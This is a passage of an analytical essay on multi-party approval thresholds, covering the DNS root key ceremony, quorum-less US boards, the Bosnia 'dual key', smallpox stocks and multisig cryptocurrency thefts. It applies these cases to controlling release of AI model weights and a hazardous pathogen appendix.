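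ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) lists, in order of preference, four options that ICANN's board approved on 16 April. IANA could hold the ceremony as planned, hold it with only American key-holders, or hold it with only staff from the Los Angeles area. As a last resort, ICANN could stop signing the root. It would have to persuade network operators everywhere to turn off their signature checks before July, when existing signatures would run out. Operators who missed the message would cut their users off from much of the internet.

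IANA used the third option. On 23 April, seven staff of ICANN or its affiliate met at the Californian site. Four outside key-holders had sent their metal keys to four different employees. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) describes how the key-holders wrapped the keys and sealed them in tamper-evident bags, which stayed shut until the ceremony. The key-holders and the auditor watched by video, and the key-holders could interrupt. The staff signed material for three quarters instead of one, so that nobody would have to meet again until early 2021.

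Some people thought this went too far. In reply to an early version of the plan on a network operators' mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) warned that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

Using stand-ins kept the system running but suspended an important part of its safeguard for one day. Employees of ICANN and its affiliate held four keys, one more than they needed, although the threshold exists to stop those organisations from acting alone. They could have carried on even if a key-holder in Mauritius had objected over the video link. However, the key-holders had consented to send their keys, and any misuse would have happened in front of cameras and a live audience. The system is mainly meant to detect misuse, so it probably kept most of its protection.

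The same trade-off would be much worse for model weights or a hazardous finding. IANA can replace a misused root key, but a lab can't recall copied weights, so a key-holder who saw the theft on video would learn of it too late. If the evaluator and the office sent their shares to the lab's staff during an emergency, the lab could open the appendix alone while it had them, or copy them and open it later.

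IANA has written down more of its emergency plan since 2020, when the design already allowed a ceremony without the minimum number of outsiders but, Davies admits, nobody had properly defined when to use it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) requires staff to try to find another date first. If they run out of time, they may drill the boxes on camera, or have the key-holders send their keys by courier if circumstances permit. A signature must normally expire within 180 days of the ceremony. Staff can sign further ahead in an emergency, but they must then hold back the extra signatures, and executives at both IANA's operator and Verisign must approve. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) records that the February 2026 ceremony produced signatures for a single quarter.

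IANA also considered building more sites, or preparing a standby key in advance. Kühne reports Davies's doubts about both in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*. Each additional site gives attackers another target and stands unused for longer between ceremonies. A standby key is useful only if the same disaster can't disable both keys, so it must be kept in a separate place almost as secure as the first.

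### Boards without enough members

Everyone involved in the root ceremony wanted it to happen. An official board, however, can stay short of members for years, because the people who appoint them may have other priorities or may prefer a board that can't act.

The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) reviews disputes over the firing and punishment of federal employees. An administrative judge decides first, and either side can then petition the board, which has three seats and needs two members to rule. From January 2017 to March 2022 it had one member or none, because Congress had not filled the seats. It could not issue final decisions on petitions, and nearly 3,800 cases piled up. According to Government Executive's *Federal employee appeals board has nearly eliminated the backlog* (2024), 226 of them were still waiting in October 2024, more than two and a half years after the board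 could rule again.

The board lost its quorum again in April 2025, after one member retired and President Trump dismissed another. The administration was cutting the federal workforce at the time, and Government Executive (2025) reports that the MSPB had received 11,166 appeals by 24 May, twice its typical annual workload. MSPB's *FAQs Absence of Board Quorum* (2025) explains that the remaining member could keep voting and staff could keep drafting decisions, but the board could not issue them.

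According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, judges went on hearing cases, and their decisions became final if neither side petitioned the board. So an agency that lost could keep the case open by filing a petition that nobody had the power to decide. About 1,300 petitions were pending by September. Trump had nominated James Woodruff in March, and the board regained its quorum when he took office on 28 October.

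With the minimum of two members, the board can't form a majority if either withdraws from a case because of a conflict of interest. FedSmith's *What Federal Employees Need to Know as MSPB Recusals Undermine Review Process* (2026) counts more than 100 withdrawals by one member and around 30 by the other up to 9 April 2026. A petition waits when the board has only one member, but if the board has two and one withdraws, its rules let the judge's decision stand. The worker then gets an answer sooner, but without the board's review.

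The MSPB's independence has also shrunk. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that a president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). A month later, the government's personnel office issued rules that move several types of appeal from the MSPB to itself (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*). An approver that is often missing is easier to replace, and here the replacement is part of the administration whose decisions employees are challenging.

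The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between American employers and unions, has five seats and needs three members to act. In December 2007 it had four members, two of whom were about to leave, so it delegated its powers to a group of three. One of the three left within days. The other two then decided nearly 600 cases, arguing that two members were enough for a quorum of the group.

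In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that two members of the National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases on their own, because the group exercising the board's powers needed three members. The ruling cancelled the decision against New Process Steel and put the two members' other decisions in doubt. The board had to reconsider roughly a hundred that parties were still contesting in court. A board can decide a labour case again, but nobody can reverse the publication of a hazardous finding if a court later rules that the approval was invalid.

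The labour board lost its quorum again in January 2025, when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, one of its three remaining members. Court orders briefly reinstated her, but the board could do little until the Senate confirmed two new members that December. It then had exactly three members, and one of their terms was due to end in August 2026. *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) concludes that one dismissal and one vacancy are enough to stop the board. The Federal Election Commission has also lost its quorum several times.

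The United States deliberately emptied the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) by blocking new appointments, which every WTO member has to accept. It complained that the body was exceeding its authority, and it blocked appointments under both Republican and Democratic presidents. The body has seven seats, and three members hear each appeal. Since 11 December 2019, when only one member remained, it has been unable to take on new appeals. The last member's term ended a year later.

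The default outcome makes this worse, because a government that loses a WTO dispute can avoid a binding result by appealing to a body with no members. A first ruling normally takes effect unless a party appeals or every government agrees to reject it, but an appealed ruling has to wait for the Appellate Body. Governments have made such appeals in roughly thirty disputes. In 2020 the European Union and other members set up a substitute arbitration system, which now covers more than fifty WTO members. It can't bind the United States, which has not joined.

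The US biosecurity board that had advised on the bird flu papers did not meet between late 2012 and October 2014. It was an advisory body, and the government did not convene it. During the gap, workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and the debate over making flu viruses more transmissible continued. The board might not have prevented any of this, but its experts had no meeting at which to raise a warning. In the summer of 2014, officials replaced about half of its members, so much of its experience was gone when it met again. It later completed major reviews of risky virus research in 2016 and 2023.

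The government office is the most likely of the three key-holders in the pathogen example to have these problems. A company or a research group can usually name a replacement within days, but replacing a senior official may require a nomination and a vote. A new administration might also leave the post empty because it dislikes the agreement.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Approvers can be missing for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A spare key-holder helps when a key is lost, but not when a government refuses to appoint anyone. Each remedy also reduces protection somewhat.

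| Cause | Example | Suitable remedy | What the remedy weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lost key | The IACR election | Spare holders and regular tests | More people can leak, or collude if the threshold stays the same |
| Travel or illness | The root ceremony of April 2020 | Named deputies and approval in advance | Deputies may be less independent, and early approval can't take account of later news |
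| A vacancy | The MSPB | Deputies who take over automatically, or members who stay until their successors arrive | People who can be replaced at any time may avoid offending whoever chooses their successor |
| Refusal to appoint | The WTO's Appellate Body | A second appointing body, or an expiry date for the requirement | The check may pass to someone less independent, or disappear |

Regular tests are among the easiest remedies for lost keys. IANA requires each holder of a recovery share to prove every year that they still have it. Suppose any two of three shares can recover a file, and each holder has a 2 percent chance per year of losing their share without noticing. If nobody checks, the chance that the file is unrecoverable after five years is about 2.6 percent. If the group checks every year and replaces any missing share, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent. The remaining risk is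 that two holders lose their shares in the same year.

A rehearsal tests whether people have their shares, and it can also reveal an outdated phone number, a deputy without the right software or a jammed lock. The lab, the evaluator and the office could rehearse with a harmless file encrypted in the same way as the appendix. Holders would still have to take out shares that might otherwise stay in a safe, and insiders would learn how the emergency procedure works. Separate shares for the harmless file would reduce this exposure, but the group would then need another way to confirm that the real shares still exist.

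Deputies reduce lockouts far more than they increase breaches, at least if absences are independent. Suppose each key-holder in a 2-of-3 scheme has a deputy who can act for them at any time, and every key-holder and deputy has a 5 percent chance of being absent and a 2 percent chance of being compromised. Adding the deputies lowers the chance of a lockout from 0.73 percent to about 0.002 percent and raises the chance of a breach from 0.12 to 0.46 percent. The group could limit the added risk by activating a deputy only when another key-holder confirms an absence. Deputies should also come from outside the organisation that the key-holder is there to check. IANA used insiders as stand-ins because it had to find people who could reach the building during a lockdown. It would have kept more of the safeguard if it had chosen independent deputies near Los Angeles in advance.

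Approval in advance works best for a narrow act with a clear trigger. The three key-holders could agree now that vaccine makers will receive one part of the appendix if the World Health Organization confirms an outbreak of the pathogen. They would then lose the chance to reconsider if, for example, one of the companies had a theft in the meantime. IANA kept some control in 2020 by storing the extra signatures and handing them over one quarter at a time. The key-holders could similarly let any one member suspend an early approval until the group can meet, but that member could then cause the delay that the approval was meant to avoid.

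Members who stay on after their terms end can cover an ordinary vacancy. MSPB members may do this for up to a year, which delayed the complete vacancy that began in 2019 but did not prevent it. This does not help when a president dismisses a member.

A deliberate refusal needs a remedy that the refusing party can't block. Under the United Nations' standard rules for commercial arbitration, for example, if one side doesn't choose its arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask an independent authority to choose one. The agreement over the appendix could let a second public body, such as the national health agency, name a key-holder if the government office has not named one within 60 days. The parties would have to write this into the original agreement, since the labour board's experience shows how risky it is to improvise a substitute quorum. The remedy also works only if the government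 can't easily dismiss the replacement.

The requirement for a missing approver's consent could instead expire. In a related approach, a bill in Congress would let workers take their cases from the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) to a federal court, another independent decision-maker, when the board can't hear them in time. Dropping the missing approver without a replacement is riskier. If the office's seat is empty and the rule still requires two approvals, the lab and the evaluator must both agree. If the rule drops to one approval, the lab can open the appendix alone and would gain from any delay in filling the seat.

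When an approver's position is vacant or an approver doesn't reply, whoever prefers the default outcome benefits. For instance, if the appendix opens automatically after a deadline, a lab that wants publicity can delay agreement on who holds the third key. Letting the approval requirement expire is usually worth this risk for a summary that warns vaccine makers, because a mistaken warning does limited harm. For the prompts or a copy of the weights, the requirement should pass to another independent approver and never expire.

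## Approvers who met and could not agree

Even if every seat is filled and nobody has lost a key, the key-holders may still fail to agree. Under a 3-of-3 rule, if the lab and the evaluator want to warn vaccine makers but the government office refuses, the appendix stays locked, and the office does not have to persuade anyone.

A deadlock, like an empty seat, benefits whoever prefers the default outcome. Every default favors someone, so the people who write a release condition are also deciding who will win future disputes. An office that prefers the default can also demand concessions in return for its vote, because it loses nothing if the meeting ends without agreement.

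Under a 2-of-3 rule, the default often makes no difference. If all three approvers vote, "release if two approve" and "release unless two object" give the same result. They can differ when someone abstains. If the lab votes yes, the evaluator votes no and the office abstains, the appendix stays locked under the first rule and is released under the second.

### Two keys for air strikes in Bosnia

During the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina, the United Nations (UN) and the NATO alliance both had to consent before NATO aircraft could attack. The UN Security Council had declared Srebrenica and five other places "safe areas", but the peacekeepers there were lightly armed and depended on NATO's aircraft. The main source is the UN's *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999). Its author, Kofi Annan, had run UN peacekeeping for much of the war, so he was partly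 judging his own decisions.

NATO approved this "dual key" arrangement in August 1993. The UN Secretary-General had to authorise the first use of air power, and after that the UN's force commander and NATO's southern commander both had to agree to each air strike. The United Nations report distinguishes such strikes, which could hit distant targets for a wider military or political purpose, from close air support, which protected peacekeepers under attack. The two organisations soon disagreed about the arrangement's purpose. NATO wanted to make the Bosnian Serbs lift the siege of Sarajevo, while UN officials worried that the Serbs would retaliate against peacekeepers.

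The UN and NATO each held back at some point. When Serb forces attacked the safe area of Goražde in April 1994, the UN asked for air support, and NATO bombing briefly stopped the shelling. The Serbs then took about 150 UN personnel hostage and shot down a NATO aircraft. NATO's commander thought the UN had endangered the pilot by asking for several passes over the target, and he refused to approve further attacks on small battlefield targets.

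By July 1995, a request for close air support from the Dutch battalion in Srebrenica had to go through a series of offices:

1. The UN's regional headquarters in Tuzla checked it.
2. The UN's headquarters for Bosnia, in Sarajevo, decided whether to pass it on.
3. In Zagreb, the force commander, General Bernard Janvier, advised the Secretary-General's special representative, Yasushi Akashi, who could approve it.
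4. NATO then had to agree and send the aircraft.

So the two keys required at least five approvals, counting Janvier's and Akashi's separately. If each approver independently approved 80 percent of justified requests, only about a third would get through (0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent).

The Serb attack on Srebrenica began on 6 July. Over the next three days, UN officers in Sarajevo turned down several Dutch requests, and UN headquarters in New York apparently never heard about them. On 9 July, the UN warned the Serbs that it would call in aircraft if they attacked a Dutch blocking position south of the town. Serb infantry advanced the next evening. UN officers in Tuzla and Sarajevo approved a request for air support, but Janvier postponed it because it was dark and the situation was confused.

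| Time on 11 July (some approximate) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | NATO aircraft are in the air, waiting for a request |
| 07:00 | Dutch soldiers wait in bunkers for air strikes they believe are automatic, while their superiors wait to hear of a new attack |
| 07:45 | The battalion asks for close air support |
| 10:00 | A request reaches Sarajevo, perhaps half an hour late because of an incomplete or wrong form, or a broken fax line |
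| 11:00 | The request reaches Zagreb and the Serbs resume their attack, but the aircraft have to refuel in Italy |
| 12:17 | Akashi approves the request |
| 14:07 | A Serb flag flies over a bakery in the town |
| 14:40 | Two aircraft drop two bombs |

The Serbs then threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees. The Dutch defence minister asked Akashi to call off the aircraft, and he did. Over the following days, Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

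Much of the delay on 11 July came from confusion, but the earlier refusals reflected a real disagreement. Annan lists four reasons why he and other senior UN officials were reluctant to use air power: it might make the UN a party to the war, the officials might be unable to stop the air strikes once they had begun, it would disrupt aid, and the Serbs might take revenge on peacekeepers. The last fear was reasonable, since the Serbs had taken hundreds of hostages after air strikes that May. More information about the Serb attack would not have removed these concerns.

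Former decision-makers at a conference reported by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015) agreed that the dual key had hampered the response. David Harland, a UN official quoted by RFE/RL, also blamed the command structure. Annan places more responsibility on the governments that created safe areas without sending enough troops to defend them. A simpler procedure would probably have brought the aircraft sooner, but we can't know whether it would have saved the town.

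### How the keys changed

After Srebrenica fell, NATO and the UN still both had to approve air strikes. In late July, the Secretary-General gave the UN's authority to approve them to the force commander, so civilian officials no longer had to agree.

On 28 August, a mortar round killed 37 people at a market in Sarajevo. Janvier was away on personal business, so the UN's key had passed to the commander in Sarajevo, General Rupert Smith. Smith waited until an exposed UN unit had left Serb territory, so that the Serbs could not take it hostage. At about eight that evening, he turned the key without consulting his superiors or the countries that had supplied troops. UN headquarters learned of it six hours later.

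NATO started bombing on 30 August. The two commanders had agreed that strikes would continue until both judged that the threat to Sarajevo had ended, so the default was now to keep bombing, and either of them could block an end to it. Akashi wrote to the Bosnian Serb leader that UN officials were "not in a position to stop those operations". The campaign ended in September with the siege lifted, although a Croatian ground offensive and American diplomacy also helped to end the war.

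The case is relevant mainly to urgent acts, such as warning vaccine makers during an outbreak. But even when there is no hurry, a key-holder may wrongly refuse to act because they would suffer for it. For example, an office that fears a diplomatic quarrel might block a warning that would embarrass an ally.

### Ties at the Federal Election Commission

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the rules on money in national elections, has six members. By law, no more than three can belong to one party, and four must agree before the commission can start an investigation, issue an advisory opinion or adopt a regulation. Congress intended these requirements to prevent partisan enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)*. If the members split three to three on whether to investigate, the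 accused normally faces no penalty.

In *Dysfunction and Deadlock*, Ravel (2017) counted Federal Election Commission enforcement cases in which the members tied on at least one alleged violation. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the share of such cases rose from 4.2 percent in 2006 to 37.5 percent in 2016, while civil penalties fell from $5.6 million to $595,000. Ravel was a Democratic commissioner, so she was a party to the dispute. She also counted a case with one tie among ten allegations the same as a case tied on all ten.

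The Washington Times (2012) counted differently and found lower figures. The commission tied on 1 percent of 2,600 enforcement votes in the four years to 2007. In the next four years, it voted on only 760 suspected cases and tied on more than 13 percent. If the two counts are comparable, ties rose about fourfold, from 26 to roughly 100. The share rose much more because the commission voted far less often.

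Neither count shows whether the blocked cases deserved an investigation. Better evidence comes from the commission's nonpartisan staff, who recommended investigating 59 cases of alleged illegal coordination between candidates and outside groups after 2010. The commission authorised seven of those investigations, according to a Democratic congressman quoted in Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023). The staff may have been wrong about some of the cases, but they probably weren't wrong about almost all of them.

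Republicans defend the ties as a deliberate part of the design. If the commission had five members and needed three votes, a party with three seats could investigate its opponents during a campaign and ignore its allies. Such an investigation could affect an election even if it found nothing. The defence is stronger when a president is willing to dismiss commissioners, as Donald Trump did with the Democrat Ellen Weintraub in 2025, because one party still can't hold four seats.

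The rule can also work against those who benefit from inaction, because the commission needed four votes to close a case as well as to pursue one. Around 2021, Democratic commissioners began leaving some tied cases open and declining to defend the commission in court, which gave complainants a chance to sue the accused directly. AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024) describes how one Democrat started voting with three Republicans in 2024 to loosen the limits on political money. This ended many of the ties, though not in the way most critics of deadlock had wanted.

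The commission has also been unable to vote for long periods, including parts of 2008 and most of the 2020 election campaign. It lost its quorum again in spring 2025 and has had only two members for the past year. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, counts more than 300 pending enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was expected to confirm two Republicans on the evening of 7 December 2026, which would bring the commission to four members.

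With four members and four votes required, each member would have a veto. If every member independently approved 90 percent of justified investigations, a full commission would approve 98 percent, but a commission of four would approve only 66 percent. The real figures are lower because of party loyalty.

### The last smallpox virus

Disagreement among governments has for decades prevented the destruction of the last known stocks of smallpox virus, which the United States and Russia hold. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. In 1996 it set a 1999 date for destroying the stocks, but it has repeatedly postponed destruction to allow more research, as Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?* recounts.

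In 2006, the member states could not agree on a new date and referred the matter to the organisation's executive board. The next year they asked for a major review of the research in time for a decision in 2011. At the 2011 meeting, the United States and Russia led the campaign to keep the virus, while Iran led a group of countries that wanted to destroy it. According to KFF, the Assembly rejected an American plan for a five-year delay and chose three years instead.

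*WHA defers to 2014 decision on smallpox virus stocks destruction* (Lim, 2011) describes this as a defeat for the United States, but the virus stocks were kept, as the United States wanted. The Assembly also repeated that the stocks should be destroyed once "crucial research" was complete (CIDRAP News, *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction*, 2011). Without a list of the experiments that count as crucial, a government can always propose another experiment. The Assembly set no date in 2014, and the question was on its agenda again in 2024.

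Supporters of destruction argue that the world would be safer without the virus, since it could escape or be stolen. Supporters of retention want it for work on vaccines, treatments and tests. Their case gained some support when countries used smallpox countermeasures against mpox, a related disease. Destruction would also protect less now that the virus might be rebuilt. In 2017, Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, another relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail.

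Retention is a reasonable default in one respect, because governments can still destroy the virus later but might struggle to replace it. However, the cumulative risk of an escape grows with time. If the chance were a hypothetical 0.1 percent a year, it would total about 2.7 percent over the 27 years since the first deadline. The two countries that hold the virus also have little reason to compromise while the talks continue.

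An AI lab could create the same problem by promising to delete a dangerous dataset "when safety research is finished". The parties could list the experiments in advance and require a new vote each year to keep the data. This would help only if the other key-holders could enforce deletion, which they can't do if the lab has its own unencrypted copy.

### Breaking a deadlock over the appendix

Key-holders can also fail to agree under a 2-of-3 rule if they have more than two options. Suppose the lab wants to publish the whole appendix, the evaluator wants to keep it locked, and the office wants to send one part to vaccine makers. Each proposal gets one vote, so the whole appendix stays locked.

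The office's proposal, partial release, can settle the disagreement if the group votes on two options at a time. The lab would rather help vaccine makers than nobody, so it joins the office in preferring partial release to secrecy. The evaluator joins the office in preferring partial release to publication. Partial release therefore wins both votes by two to one. This works because all three positions lie on a scale from secrecy to openness. If the office thought that favouring a few companies was worse than both secrecy and publication, each option could lose to one of the others, and whoever chose the order of the votes could decide the result.

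**A tie-breaker** is useful when two parties must agree. Suppose again that each key-holder independently approves 90 percent of rightful requests and 10 percent of wrongful ones. If the lab and the evaluator must both say yes, they approve 81 percent of rightful requests and 1 percent of wrongful ones, and disagree on 18 percent of each kind. If an equally accurate third person decides the split cases, about 97 percent of rightful requests and 3 percent of wrongful ones are approved, the same as under an ordinary 2-of-3 rule. But the third person has to read the hazardous material only when the first two disagree.

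A party that expects the tie-breaker's support has little reason to compromise. One remedy, used in American baseball salary disputes, is to have each side submit a proposal and let the tie-breaker choose only between them. An extreme proposal is then likely to lose. The three key-holders should name the tie-breaker before they know what the first dispute will be about, because afterwards each would look for an ally.

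A deadline can shift the burden to whoever wants to delay, as fixed disclosure dates do with software companies. If the part of the report for vaccine makers goes out after 14 days unless two key-holders object, the office can't block it by abstaining. The 14 days should start only when all three have the full report, or the lab could withhold awkward details until time ran out. A badly chosen deadline can reward delay, as the FEC's five-year limit does for people accused of breaking election law.

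The vote thresholds for releasing and withholding determine how often the default applies. Suppose n key-holders each vote yes or no, r votes are enough to release the material, and w votes are enough to keep it locked. If r + w equals n + 1, one side always wins, but if the sum is larger, some votes decide nothing. With three key-holders and two votes needed either way, the sum is four, so there is always a decision. If release needs three votes and withholding needs two, a 2–1 vote for release decides nothing. The FEC had six members and needed four votes either to pursue a case or to close it, so a 3–3 split did neither.

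A gap is acceptable if the parties have chosen what happens during it. They could keep the prompts locked and meet again in 90 days. It would be better to have no gap for the part that vaccine makers need.

**Escalation** sends the dispute to someone else. A minister can decide within hours, but if the office reports to that minister, it effectively gets a second vote. A court is more independent, but it is slower, and its judges and staff may have to read the prompts. Courts are also better at deciding whether the parties followed their agreement than whether a biological method is dangerous, so a court suits a dispute over whether the office missed a deadline, while an independent scientific panel would be a better judge of whether vaccine makers need the material. The parties should allow only one level of appeal, since each extra level causes delay, as it did in Bosnia.

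### When a deadlock is the safeguard working

Sometimes the key-holders should not try to break a deadlock. Suppose the lab and the office want to publish a model's weights, but the evaluator refuses because its tests show that anyone could remove the safeguards in an afternoon. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the weights stay private. The lab can improve the model and ask again next month, but nobody can undo publication. A tie-breaker would make it easier to publish the weights before anyone had fixed the problem.

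The case for leaving a deadlock in place is weaker when waiting also causes irreversible harm. If people are already catching the pathogen described in the appendix, keeping vaccine makers uninformed could cause deaths that a later vote can't undo. The advance approval described earlier, which takes effect once an outbreak is confirmed, would release the warning despite the deadlock but keep the prompts locked.

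An evaluator that blocks publication because of a failed test is doing its job, but an office that blocks a warning to protect a domestic company is misusing its veto. It can be hard to tell these apart from a single vote, so the rules could require each objector to give a written reason and say what evidence would change its mind. If the evaluator asks for a test and the lab's model passes it, the evaluator should either approve or explain what new problem it has found. Over several disputes, the other approvers could also check whether the office applies the same standard to foreign and domestic companies.

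## Approvers who were deceived, taken over or never independent

A captured key-holder votes the way someone else wants, but can still give a careful written reason for every vote. If one person controls enough key-holders, requiring five approvals protects no better than requiring one.

### Evidence from stolen cryptocurrency

The largest body of evidence on thresholds under attack comes from cryptocurrency. Companies that hold large sums of it often use multi-signature wallets, which pay out only when a set number of key-holders have signed. Thieves attack them constantly. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the exchange Binance stopped 57 North Korean attempts to break in during 2026, but another attempt succeeded in October.

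Guarding weights differs from guarding money in several ways. Stolen money disappears from the owner's account, and anyone can see on the ledger where it went, while a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place. Other companies can freeze some stolen money, as they did with about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion taken from Binance, but nobody can freeze a copied file. Weights probably attract fewer attackers, because almost any thief can spend money but only a few groups have the computers to run a large model. Those few may be just as skilled, since investigators blame North Korea for all three of the thefts below.

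Wallets that withstand an attack also rarely make the news, so the cases show how thresholds fail but provide little evidence of how often they do.

| Case | Signatures needed | Loss | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | About $540 million | One company held four keys and could still use a fifth |
| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 | About $1.5 billion | Every signer trusted the same altered screen |
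| Drift, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | About $285 million | Two signers approved in advance, and no delay followed |

### Ronin: nine keys and one company

Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", which paid a withdrawal once five of nine computers, called validators, had signed it.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, one short of the threshold. In November 2021, a surge of players overloaded the network, and Axie DAO, a community organisation that ran another validator, let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the arrangement ended in December but nobody withdrew the permission. Hackers later got into Sky Mavis's systems through an employee, took over its four validators, and used the old permission to get the fifth signature.

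On 23 March 2022, the attackers took 173,600 ether, a cryptocurrency, and 25.5 million tokens worth a dollar each. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times, puts the value at about $540 million at the time, while Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* gives a higher figure. The theft was recorded on a public ledger, but according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis noticed it only six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. If someone copied a company's model weights, the company would still have the originals, so no customer would run into a similar problem and report it.

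Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of thresholds, that each key-holder has a 2 percent chance of being compromised. With nine independent key-holders, the chance of a breach under a 5-of-9 rule is about 1 in 2.7 million. If one company holds four of the keys, the chance rises to about 1 in 520, because a thief who has taken over the company needs only one more key. If the company controls five, the chance is 1 in 50, the same as with a single key-holder.

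The lesson from Ronin is to count independent controllers instead of keys, and to treat everyone with permission to use a key as one of its controllers. Sky Mavis responded by adding validators, aiming for 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. That helps only if other organisations run most of them and the number of required signatures also rises. In the pathogen example, a short-staffed evaluator might let the lab's engineers operate its share for a few weeks. The lab would then control two of the three approvals until someone remembered to end the arrangement, so any such permission should have an end date from the start.

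### Bybit: three signers and one screen

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, required three executives to sign large transfers. On 21 February 2025, they approved what looked like a routine transfer of ether between two company accounts, but it sent the ether to thieves. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean group that the bureau calls TraderTraitor.

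The executives approved transfers through a web page run by Safe, a wallet software company. According to investigators cited by DL News, the attack began on a Safe developer's computer. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that the hackers altered the page so that it showed the expected transfer but sent something else to be signed.

Each signer had a separate device that held the signing key and could display some details of the request. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said that all the signers had seen the correct address on the web page and that he had not checked the details on his device. Checking them might not have been enough, because such devices don't show everything the user is signing, according to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B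 Bybit Hack*. Trail of Bits recommends computing the request's hash on a separate, secure computer and comparing it with the one on the device. The firm inferred some of Bybit's practices from outside and says it may have some details wrong.

The three executives signed honestly, so the fraud required no stolen keys or bribes. The second and third signatures added nothing because all three executives relied on the same information. If each had checked independently, with only a 50 percent chance of spotting the fraud, it would have got past all three one time in eight.

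A shared weakness can defeat a much larger threshold. In November 2026, a thief took about $12.6 million from Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange service, using key shares stolen from its validators (Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026)). A transaction needed 100 of the 150 validators, and Chainflip changed the key every three days, according to White, in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, which should have made it very hard to steal enough shares in time. But the validators' software used the same networking library, and Chainflip says a flaw in it exposed the shares. The first theft came less than 20 hours after the attacker registered with the network, based on the times in Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*. Chainflip is still investigating and has not confirmed every step. The case fits the earlier calculation that no threshold protects against a cause that compromises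 every key-holder at once.

Each approver should verify the request by a separate route. When someone asks to open the pathogen appendix, the office could compute the hash of its own copy of the file, use a device that the lab did not supply, and phone the requester on a number it already had. But separate devices don't help if they all display the same misleading document. If the lab writes the only summary of what its model can do, the evaluator and the office will both believe it, so at least one of them needs to run its own tests. Using separate routes means maintaining more software and getting more false alarms when two systems describe the same request differently.

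### Drift: approvals that did not expire

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, let any two members of its five-member Security Council change its rules with immediate effect. On 1 April 2026, thieves used two members' approvals to make themselves administrators and then withdrew about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026).

The preparation took about six months. People who claimed to work for a trading firm approached Drift's staff at a conference, met them again at events in several countries and deposited $1 million of their own on the platform. The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026) reports that they had convincing employment histories and that the ones who turned up in person were not North Korean. An ordinary background check might well have cleared them.

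BlockSec concluded that two council members had signed misleading requests without realising what they were approving, and that nobody had stolen their keys. Drift later said in its full account that the group may also have infected staff devices, so exactly how the group obtained the approvals is unsettled.

A signed transaction on Solana normally expires within minutes if nobody uses it. In its first statement, quoted in Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million from Solana* (2026), Drift said the attackers had used durable nonces, which keep a signed transaction valid indefinitely. This let them collect approvals and choose when to use them. On 27 March, Drift happened to replace a council member, which cancelled their approvals. By 30 March, they had two approvals again. BlockSec suggests the change may even have helped them, since signers expect unusual requests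 during a handover.

**Approvals should expire.** *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Solana's developers proposed in November to remove durable nonces, with the removal planned for 2027. The feature has legitimate uses, because people who keep their keys offline need time between signing a transaction and sending it. Exchanges would have to find another way to get that time.

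The same trade-off applies if the key-holders of the pathogen appendix approve a release to vaccine makers in advance, in case of an outbreak. Someone could also misuse such an approval years later. The parties can limit this risk by naming the recipients and the exact part of the appendix to be released, renewing the approval every year, and seeking approval again whenever a key-holder changes.

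**A waiting period** gives people time to notice a bad approval. Suppose someone reviews pending requests once a day and has a 70 percent chance of recognising a fraudulent one each time. If the daily chances are independent, about 3 percent of fraudulent requests get through a three-day wait. Such a delay suits copying weights better than a shutdown or an outbreak warning.

Someone also has to be watching and know how to cancel. At Chainflip, an automatic alert went out eight minutes after the first theft, but the alert system was still being tested and had often been wrong, so nobody acted on it for another 52 minutes. In that time the thief emptied a second vault. Binance lost time in October because its staff had to work out how to revoke access while the theft was under way.

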